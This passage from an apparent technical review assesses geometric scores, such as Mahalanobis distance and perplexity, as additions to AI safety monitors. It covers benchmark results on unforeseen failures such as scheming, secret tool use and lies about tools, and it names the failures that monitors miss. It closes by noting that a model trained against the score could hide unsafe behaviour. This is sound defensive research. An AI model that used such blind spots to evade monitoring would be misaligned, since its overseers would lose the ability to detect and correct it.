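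A behaviour may also be easy to read with a probe but hard to steer. When the two groups overlapped along the steering direction, Braun trained a linear classifier that still separated them completely. This is weak evidence, though, because a linear classifier with 4,096 weights can usually fit the 1,000 representations it was trained on, whatever their labels. Testing the classifier on held-out data would show whether it can read the behaviour.

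### Signal-to-noise ratio

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 38 datasets, 26 on personality and attitudes, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. Their best predictor compares the length of the steering vector with the spread within each group:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

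where Tr Σ is a group's total variance over all coordinates. They measured steerability as the slope of the answer-score difference against the steering strength λ. Over all models, datasets and layers, its correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variance.

The table compares this with three other measures. Manifold capacity depends on how few random dimensions are enough to separate the two groups. The researchers estimated intrinsic dimension by applying TwoNN to the differences between paired representations.

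| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Intrinsic dimension was the weakest predictor and nearly useless once the researchers controlled for layer. Higher dimension went with better steering on the safety and truthfulness datasets, but with worse steering on the personality datasets in all six models. A developer therefore couldn't know in advance whether a high value predicted better or worse steering.

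The signal-to-noise ratio depends partly on the length of the steering vector, and a longer vector gives a steeper slope for the same λ. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether length alone could explain the results by using squared length as the predictor on the personality datasets. The full ratio generally predicted better, with one exception among the six models, so length isn't the whole explanation. These correlations also treat each combination of dataset and layer as a separate case, although neighbouring layers resemble each other.

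To find out why the ratio works, they built artificial activations from a known target direction and many background directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the target direction. They suggest that steering fails when the training pairs don't recover the right direction.

That correlation is less surprising than it looks. In the artificial data, the two groups differ on average only along the target direction, so the steering vector can miss it only through sampling error. If the background varies independently between the two members of each pair, the cosine similarity with the true direction is roughly

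1 / √(1 + 1/(n·R)),

where n is the number of pairs and R is the true signal-to-noise ratio. With the 400 pairs they used, this is 0.89 when R is 0.01 and 0.53 when R is 0.001. A high ratio leads to good recovery almost by definition.

Sampling error is probably not the main problem with steering vectors in real models. For most of Braun's 36 datasets, a vector computed from 150 training pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500, although this overstates the agreement because the smaller sets were drawn from the larger one. More training pairs would therefore hardly change many of the weak vectors, and the behaviours they target may not correspond to a single direction.

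### Density among feature directions

Developers can also steer with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that has many features but uses only a few at once to rebuild each activation vector. Each feature has a decoder direction, and the autoencoder adds up the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is active. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, and steer by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation vector.

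The right multiple varies from feature to feature, and finding it takes many trials. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked in *Look Before You Steer* whether the decoder directions alone could predict the right multiple. They scored each feature's density as the average cosine similarity between its direction and the 50 nearest directions of other features. They chose features that were more active on harmful prompts than on neutral text and that measurably affected the model's output. For each feature, they tried eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts and recorded the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

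The table shows the rank correlation between density and the strength needed to reach the target, among the features that reached it. A negative value means that features in denser regions tended to need less strength.

| Model and layer | Depth | Features that reached the target | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 88 of 100 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, four times as many features | 77% | 89 of 100 | −0.44 |
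| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 73 of 100 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 73 of 75 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 54 of 100 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 300 of 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 300 of 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 50% | 98 of 113 | about 0 |

The score ranks features but does not give the steering strength to use. Regressions on density and two other measures explained at most 7% of the variance in log strength on held-out features, and only 2.5% in the condition with the strongest rank correlation. Khan and colleagues attribute the poor fit to their coarse grid of strengths, since most features needed 2, 3 or 5. But the rank correlations used the same grid, so the relationship may also be irregular.

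The ranking could still save work, because a full test of one feature takes 800 steered answers and the density score needs none. On Gemma-2-2B with the larger set of features, density predicted the required steering strength better (rank correlation −0.44) than a trial run at a strength of 1 (−0.34).

At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, close to the output, the correlation was −0.13 and not significant. Steering there often produced incoherent text, because the same nominal strengths applied about 2.5 times as much force as at layer 22. In the larger Gemma model, 46% of features at layer 36 never reached the target. Khan and colleagues conclude that the prediction weakens with depth, but in Gemma-2-2B the correlation became stronger between layers 20 and 22 before losing significance at layer 24.

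On Qwen3-8B, including the 15 features that never reached the target changed the correlation to +0.28. Features in crowded regions were more likely to fail in this model, so a developer following the rule from Gemma would have tried the wrong features first. Khan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the autoencoder's training method combined with the removal of some extreme activations. The training method alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama autoencoder was trained the same way and showed the usual sign.

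This density measures how closely a dictionary's directions crowd together, which has little to do with the density of data points. It needs no reference set, but it depends on the dictionary. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.19 with 16,384 features and 0.32 with 65,536, although the language model and its activations were the same. Because the score is the same for every request, it cannot flag one on which a probe is wrong, but it can help a developer choose a feature.

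### Ease of steering and correct interpretation

A feature that is easy to steer may still have the wrong label. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 3 units of one also moves the activations 1.2 units along the other. Steering with a crowded feature can therefore increase refusals through its neighbours, even if the feature itself represents something else, such as a topic that often appears in harmful requests.

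Khan and colleagues found signs of this on Gemma-2-9B. They averaged the directions of the selected features to get a refusal direction, then measured how well each feature's neighbours aligned with it. The average alignment was 0.129 for easy features and 0.038 for hard ones. The comparison is slightly circular, because a crowded group of selected features also pulls the average towards itself, but it suggests that density predicts ease partly because several related directions move together. The same overlap could cause side effects, which the study did not measure. The study also tested only refusal, and its keyword classifier missed 42.5% of refusals.

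Checking an interpretation requires an experiment, such as switching the feature off and comparing the result with what its label or attribution predicts. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for attributions to sparse-autoencoder features in 100 sentences. Scores computed for each sentence were better than scores averaged over sentences at predicting which features mattered. This advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence, so it came from distinguishing active features from inactive ones. The sentence-level scores were still better at predicting whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

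## Adding a geometric score to a safety monitor

A geometric score can help a monitor catch kinds of failure it wasn't trained on, but the gains so far are modest. In the main test, adding Mahalanobis distance to a trained safety classifier raised the average share of unsafe conversations caught from 38.8% to 44.8%, without causing more false alarms on familiar safe conversations. However, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding a few Swahili examples to the reference set largely fixed this.

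A developer who wants to add such a score has to:

1. collect a reference set of safe conversations, and choose the layer and token whose vectors will represent them;
2. fit the score to those vectors;
3. set an alarm threshold on safe traffic that was not part of the fit;
4. combine the score with the existing monitor;
5. decide what happens to a flagged conversation;
6. update the reference set and the threshold as the traffic and the model change.

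### A test with unforeseen failures

Commercial guard models have already been trained on most known failures, which makes it hard to test how a monitor handles unforeseen ones. For their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset of 85,164 conversations. One language model wrote the replies, and another judged how harmful they were.

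MOOD tests monitors on seven kinds of failure that the training data leave out. Four involve unusual prompts: jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), lies about missing or failed tools, secret use of tools, and insecure code. The other three pair familiar prompts with unusual replies, in which the assistant schemes, flatters the user extremely, or tries to control what the user does. Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for each failure. It usually found matches in under 1% of conversations, and most of those matches were false positives.

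### Choosing the reference set, layer and token

Feng and colleagues fitted one Gaussian distribution to vectors from the safe training conversations, which served as the reference set. They took the vectors from the guard model's last layer, at the last token. With these vectors, the method raised average recall on Gemma-2-9B by 6 percentage points over the guard model alone. Averaging over tokens, taking the maximum of each coordinate, or using the original Gemma model instead of the guard model raised it by only 0.5 to 1.8 points.

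They suggest that the last token works best because the guard model's classifier reads that vector, so training concentrates safety information there. However, they compared these options on the unseen failures. A developer preparing for unknown failures couldn't make that comparison and might pick a worse option.

The company in the running example has 450 training prompts, which are too few to estimate a covariance matrix, so it would have to add ordinary traffic. That traffic should cover the languages, topics and lengths of its users' prompts, and the company should check it for harmful requests.

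### Setting the threshold on held-out traffic

The company can't set the threshold on the reference set itself, because the fit makes those vectors look closer than new ones. With n reference vectors of D coordinates, the average squared Mahalanobis distance within the reference set is always D·(n − 1)/n. For new vectors from the same Gaussian distribution, the average is about

D·n / (n − D − 2).

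With 10,000 reference vectors and 4,096 coordinates, the average score is about 4,100 for the reference set and 6,900 for new requests. A threshold that flagged 1% of the reference set would therefore flag almost every new request. With 100,000 reference vectors, the average for new requests falls to about 4,270, which is still well above the reference average given a normal spread of only about 90.

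Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of 2,160 separate safe conversations exceeded it. Only about 22 conversations lie above it, so the actual false positive rate could be between about 0.6% and 1.5%. A company that wanted a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision would need about 21,600 safe conversations.

Instead of fixing a rate, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much the developers want to avoid disturbing ordinary users.

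### Combining the score with the guard model

Mahalanobis distances in MOOD typically range from 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues combine them in a weighted sum:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ·S_OOD(x),

where S_OOD is the detector's score and λ its weight. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 6. A familiar safe conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 2. An unfamiliar one with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 90 gets 7, which sets off the alarm even though the guard model considers it safe.

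They chose λ using only familiar kinds of failure, which kept the seven unseen failures out of the tuning. For each λ, the threshold has to be reset so that 1% of safe conversations exceed it. They then gave the detector as much influence as possible by taking the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. But this rule does not account for unfamiliar but harmless conversations. A developer who has some of these could also limit λ by the number of false alarms it causes on them.

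The second detector tested was perplexity. Its score was the average surprise per token of a language model trained to predict safe conversations. A combined detector put the two scores on the same scale and averaged them.

### Results on the unseen failures

The table gives the share of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught with Gemma-2-9B, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
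|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
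| Reported average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The reported average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Without them, Mahalanobis distance raises recall from 31.3% to 38.1%, and adding perplexity raises it to 39.2%. Jailbreaks account for the largest part of the gain. No monitor caught even 10% of the lies about tools, the secret tool use or the insecure code, and adding perplexity to Mahalanobis distance worsened detection of all three.

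Perplexity fails on tool deception because only a few tokens in such a conversation are surprising, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. It does better on flattery because flattering replies contain surprising words throughout.

To understand the Mahalanobis results, Feng and colleagues plotted the leading principal components of a guard model's vectors. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Adding the distance gave the largest relative improvements on failures far from that line, such as insecure code. But recall on these failures started near zero, so even a large relative gain can still leave it below 4%. Many unseen failures also lay close to the familiar data, so distance cannot distinguish them from it.

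Mahalanobis distance also helped in the other five models, and across all six it raised average recall on the unseen failures by 3 to 9 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with both detectors caught 29.9% of these failures, slightly more than the 28.5% that a 32-billion-parameter guard model caught alone. But the benefit depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. With Gemma-2-9B, the gain in reported average recall was 12.2 points at a false positive rate of 2% and 1.2 points at 0.5%.

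When labelled failures are available, a supervised probe does much better than distance alone. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models and tested them on harmful requests, hateful text and adversarial attacks. At a false positive rate of 5%, Mahalanobis distance caught 26% to 64% of the unsafe cases, depending on the model, while a linear probe trained with unsafe examples caught 88% to 96%. The probe had the advantage of training on examples of the kinds of harm to be detected, which a developer doesn't have when a failure is new.

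### Catching unsafe conversations and predicting errors

MOOD measures how many unsafe conversations a monitor catches, not how well distance predicts the guard model's errors. The guard model misses 68.7% of the unseen failures on average, and adding Mahalanobis distance reduces those misses by a tenth. The weighted sum raises the suspicion score of every unfamiliar conversation, so it can catch a failure the guard model missed but can't show that an alarm about an unfamiliar conversation is false.

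The Swahili test shows how different the two goals are. The guard model alone correctly flagged none of the 500 harmless Swahili conversations, while the combined monitor flagged 492. A developer looking for unforeseen failures might accept these alarms as a precaution. But if the developer had used the distance to identify where the guard model was unreliable, all 492 flags would have been wrong.

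MOOD has the labels needed to test distance as a reliability flag, but its results combine the two scores before counting anything.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection on "quirky" models

A detector might do better if it flagged answers that the model produced in an unusual way, rather than unusual conversations. Paul Christiano proposed this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. The developer needs to detect when the model's internal activity differs from normal, but doesn't need to understand how the model works.

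*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to answer correctly when a prompt contained "Alice" or a similar name, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained "Bob" or a similar name. Each group had 16 names, so that detectors could not succeed by recognising a single word. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with 12 other names from each group, and the detectors had to rank the Bob-like prompts as more unusual than the Alice-like ones.

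They tried many detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and scores computed from attributions. The table gives AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance on the activations, averaged over layers.

| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Multiplication | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| City populations | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.81 | 0.51 |
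| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Mahalanobis distance worked well on arithmetic in both models but was close to chance on every other task in Llama. Llama never learned to switch to the shortcut on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was no unusual behaviour to detect. But the detector also failed on city populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn to switch.

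In the science questions, the reference set differed from the test set in a way unrelated to the names. The answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so every test question was unfamiliar, whichever name it contained.

Changing the geometric score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for a count of sparse-autoencoder features that never appeared in the reference set. They correlated at only 0.60 with those for an attribution-based detector. That detector sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal, but simply joining the activation and attribution features did not improve the results.

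The separation between the two kinds of prompt mattered more. Johnston and colleagues measured it by dividing the squared distance between the group means by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A developer can't compute the ratio in advance, though, because it requires examples of the unusual behaviour.

The detectors also did not depend on whether the answer was wrong. Mahalanobis distance picked out the Bob-like prompts slightly better on questions where the shortcut happens to give the correct answer (AUROC 0.83 for Mistral and 0.75 for Llama) than on questions where it gives a different one (0.79 and 0.71). The distance may therefore detect a change in how the model is working, or only a difference in the kind of name, but not the errors themselves. An alarm on a correct answer is still useful for finding hidden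 shortcuts, but it is a false alarm for someone who wants to know which answers to trust.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and more realistic tests.

### Deciding what a flag triggers

Because unsafe conversations are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good monitor. Suppose a company handles 100,000 conversations, and 100 of them are unsafe in ways that were absent from its guard model's training data. With MOOD's average recall, the guard model would catch about 31 of them, and the version with Mahalanobis distance about 38. Each would raise about 1,000 false alarms. If 1,000 of the harmless conversations were in a language missing from the reference set, the geometric score would nearly double the number of false alarms.

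Automatically blocking every flagged conversation would therefore disrupt many ordinary users. A flag can instead trigger a second check, by a person or a stronger monitor. Logging the guard score and the distance separately would help the reviewer, because the total does not show whether a conversation looked harmful or only unfamiliar.

A developer could also use a cascade, which spends the same reviewing budget on the cases where the probe is least certain and requires no geometric measurements. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. A cascade could beat Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

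McKenzie and colleagues found similar savings in compute. They averaged the probe's score with a second monitor's score for the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. When the second monitor was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, having it check 40% of conversations worked as well as having it check all of them without the probe. Weaker second monitors often helped too, which suggests that probes and language models make different mistakes. With the strongest monitor, Llama-3.3-70B, adding the probe reduced compute but did not improve accuracy.

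They do not recommend routing by the median in a real deployment, where finding a high-stakes conversation would only lead to further checks. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was probably near the boundary between the two classes. But if only 1% of real traffic is high-stakes, the median conversation is an ordinary one, and the cascade would use its budget on cases that the probe can already classify easily.

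A geometric score can complement a cascade by flagging unfamiliar conversations, because a cascade accepts the probe's confident errors. A fair test would fix the number of conversations sent to the stronger monitor, replace some of the uncertain ones with unfamiliar ones that the probe classifies confidently, and count the errors the system corrects. Neither Kramár and colleagues nor McKenzie and colleagues route conversations by distance, so their results do not show which mix of uncertain and unfamiliar conversations is best.

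### Harmless novelty

Among the detectors in MOOD, Mahalanobis distance reacted most strongly to harmless but unfamiliar inputs. With Mahalanobis distance, the guard model flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, compared with 10.9% with perplexity. Perplexity caught 36.3% of the unseen failures, only slightly fewer than the 38.1% caught with Mahalanobis distance. Perplexity might be the better choice for a service with many unfamiliar languages and topics, unless the developer can keep the reference set up to date.

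Updating the reference set can take very few examples. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to it, the share of other Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%.

The covariance matrix explains why so few examples have such a large effect. Suppose all Swahili conversations differ from the reference mean by the same shift, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of q. Adding m of them to n reference conversations increases the variance along that shift. If m is much smaller than n, the squared distance falls to about

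q / (1 + q·m/n),

which can never exceed n/m. With n = 40,000 and m = 20, a squared distance of 10,000 falls to about 1,670, and even an enormous one falls below 2,000. The differences between individual Swahili conversations remain, so some may still be flagged.

Adding 20 unsafe conversations of one kind by mistake could also hide that kind of failure from the detector, so a person or a trusted monitor has to check new reference examples. Even correctly labelled additions have a drawback, because the detector no longer treats Swahili as a warning sign in unsafe conversations either. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall on it doesn't show how large this drawback is.

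Chen and colleagues found the same weakness with a different score. Their method describes each conversation by its sparse-autoencoder features, keeping only those that are active most often. It then groups the safe conversations into clusters and measures how far a conversation is from the nearest cluster centre. When the test included two new kinds of harmless text, the method's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. In three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the harmless text was often farther from the nearest centre than the unsafe text was.

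They corrected this by rescaling the scores separately within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, which raised the AUROC to between 0.96 and 0.99. The correction works because the unsafe texts fell mostly into a few clusters and the new harmless texts mostly into a few others. But the calibration examples came from the same sources as the test examples, so the result only shows how to reduce false alarms after someone has noticed the new kind of harmless text.

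*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies pretrained models that make predictions from tables, gives a theoretical reason to expect that first wave. It shows that a large enough harmless shift will set off any monitor that uses only features. In its experiments, small harmless shifts caused few alarms.

### Retraining on new examples

Once a developer has labelled examples of a new failure, retraining the monitor may help more than adding a geometric score. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on about 8,000 artificial conversations, then trained it further on a few labelled conversations of the kind it would monitor, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 of these examples clearly improved its average AUROC, and with more it outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained only on those did worse than one also trained on the artificial data.

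Balanced examples are hard to get when a failure is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 examples of spam or dishonest answers. Pairing these with hundreds or thousands of ordinary examples, instead of an equal number, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. Doubling the rare examples with artificial ones from a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but adding enough artificial examples to multiply them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the gain in recall did not extend to spam text messages, so a new form of deception could need more examples.

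Retraining can also help with failures that the new examples don't cover. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B guard models on six of MOOD's seven unseen failures and tested each model on the seventh. Average recall on the held-out failure was 51.8%, compared with 31.3% for the original guard model and 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance.

Part of this gain comes from similarities between some of the failures, such as the two kinds of tool deception. To distinguish this from the benefit of variety, they also trained a separate guard model on each added failure and counted a conversation as caught if any of these models flagged it. A single model trained on everything caught much more scheming (82% against 58%) and secret tool use (41% against 24%), but fewer jailbreaks (61% against 69%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, because several models that each have a 1% false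 positive rate can have a higher rate when combined.

Recall on insecure code was only 2% even after the broader training. A developer should therefore label known failures and train the monitor on them first, then test whether distance still finds anything the improved monitor misses.

### Long conversations

A score that averages over tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a long conversation. Kramár and colleagues hid cyberattack requests among computer code in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. Both probes had worked much better on short prompts.

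Taking the highest score over tokens avoids this dilution but can cause too many false alarms. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Although its training data contained no long prompts, it missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts lowered the misses to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

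A geometric score has the same trade-off. Suppose a developer measures the distance for every ten-token window, and each window has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. A conversation of 1,000 tokens has 100 separate windows, so the monitor would falsely flag about 1% of such conversations. A conversation of 900,000 tokens has 90,000 windows and would produce nine false alarms on average, so the monitor would flag nearly every conversation of that length. Real windows are not independent, but the developer should still measure the false positive rate separately for short and long conversations.

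### Drift and updates

A threshold that works on one kind of traffic can fail on another, even if the score still separates safe from unsafe cases. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors, uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep the intended false positive rate on new harmless traffic, and warns that curated prompts can differ greatly from what real users write. *SpecGuard* (2026) tested a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour. The detector's signal survived in all four kinds of text tested, but its normal level varied between them. The paper recommends choosing a new threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector.

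Operators can watch for such changes by comparing recent scores with older ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With windows of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 steps after a change. On mixed production traffic, it raised 5.4 times as many false alarms unless the operator recalibrated it. Most of the test changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the experiment measured whether the alarm detected a change in scores, not a drop in the classifier's accuracy.

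*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes an alarm that is closer to a reliability flag. The alarm estimates the probability that each of a safety classifier's verdicts is correct, and counts the low estimates separately for each type of verdict. It goes off when enough evidence has accumulated that low estimates are more frequent than they were during an initial period without drift. A company could use distance as one input to the estimate of correctness, if tests on labelled errors showed that it helped.

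Updating the monitored model changes its representations, so old reference vectors are no longer a valid comparison. The company should keep the reference texts as well as their vectors, so that it can run the texts through the new model and refit the score. For probes left unchanged after an update, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes two ways to reset the threshold. One uses stored harmless prompts to restore the target false positive rate. The other needs no labels and sets the threshold to flag the same share of current traffic as before, such as the top 2% of conversations. This keeps the alarm rate steady, but it would also hide a real increase in harmful requests that happened at the same time.

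If training rewards a model for keeping the geometric score low, the model may behave unsafely while its representations look ordinary. Changing the threshold or enlarging the reference set would not reliably reveal the unsafe behavior.
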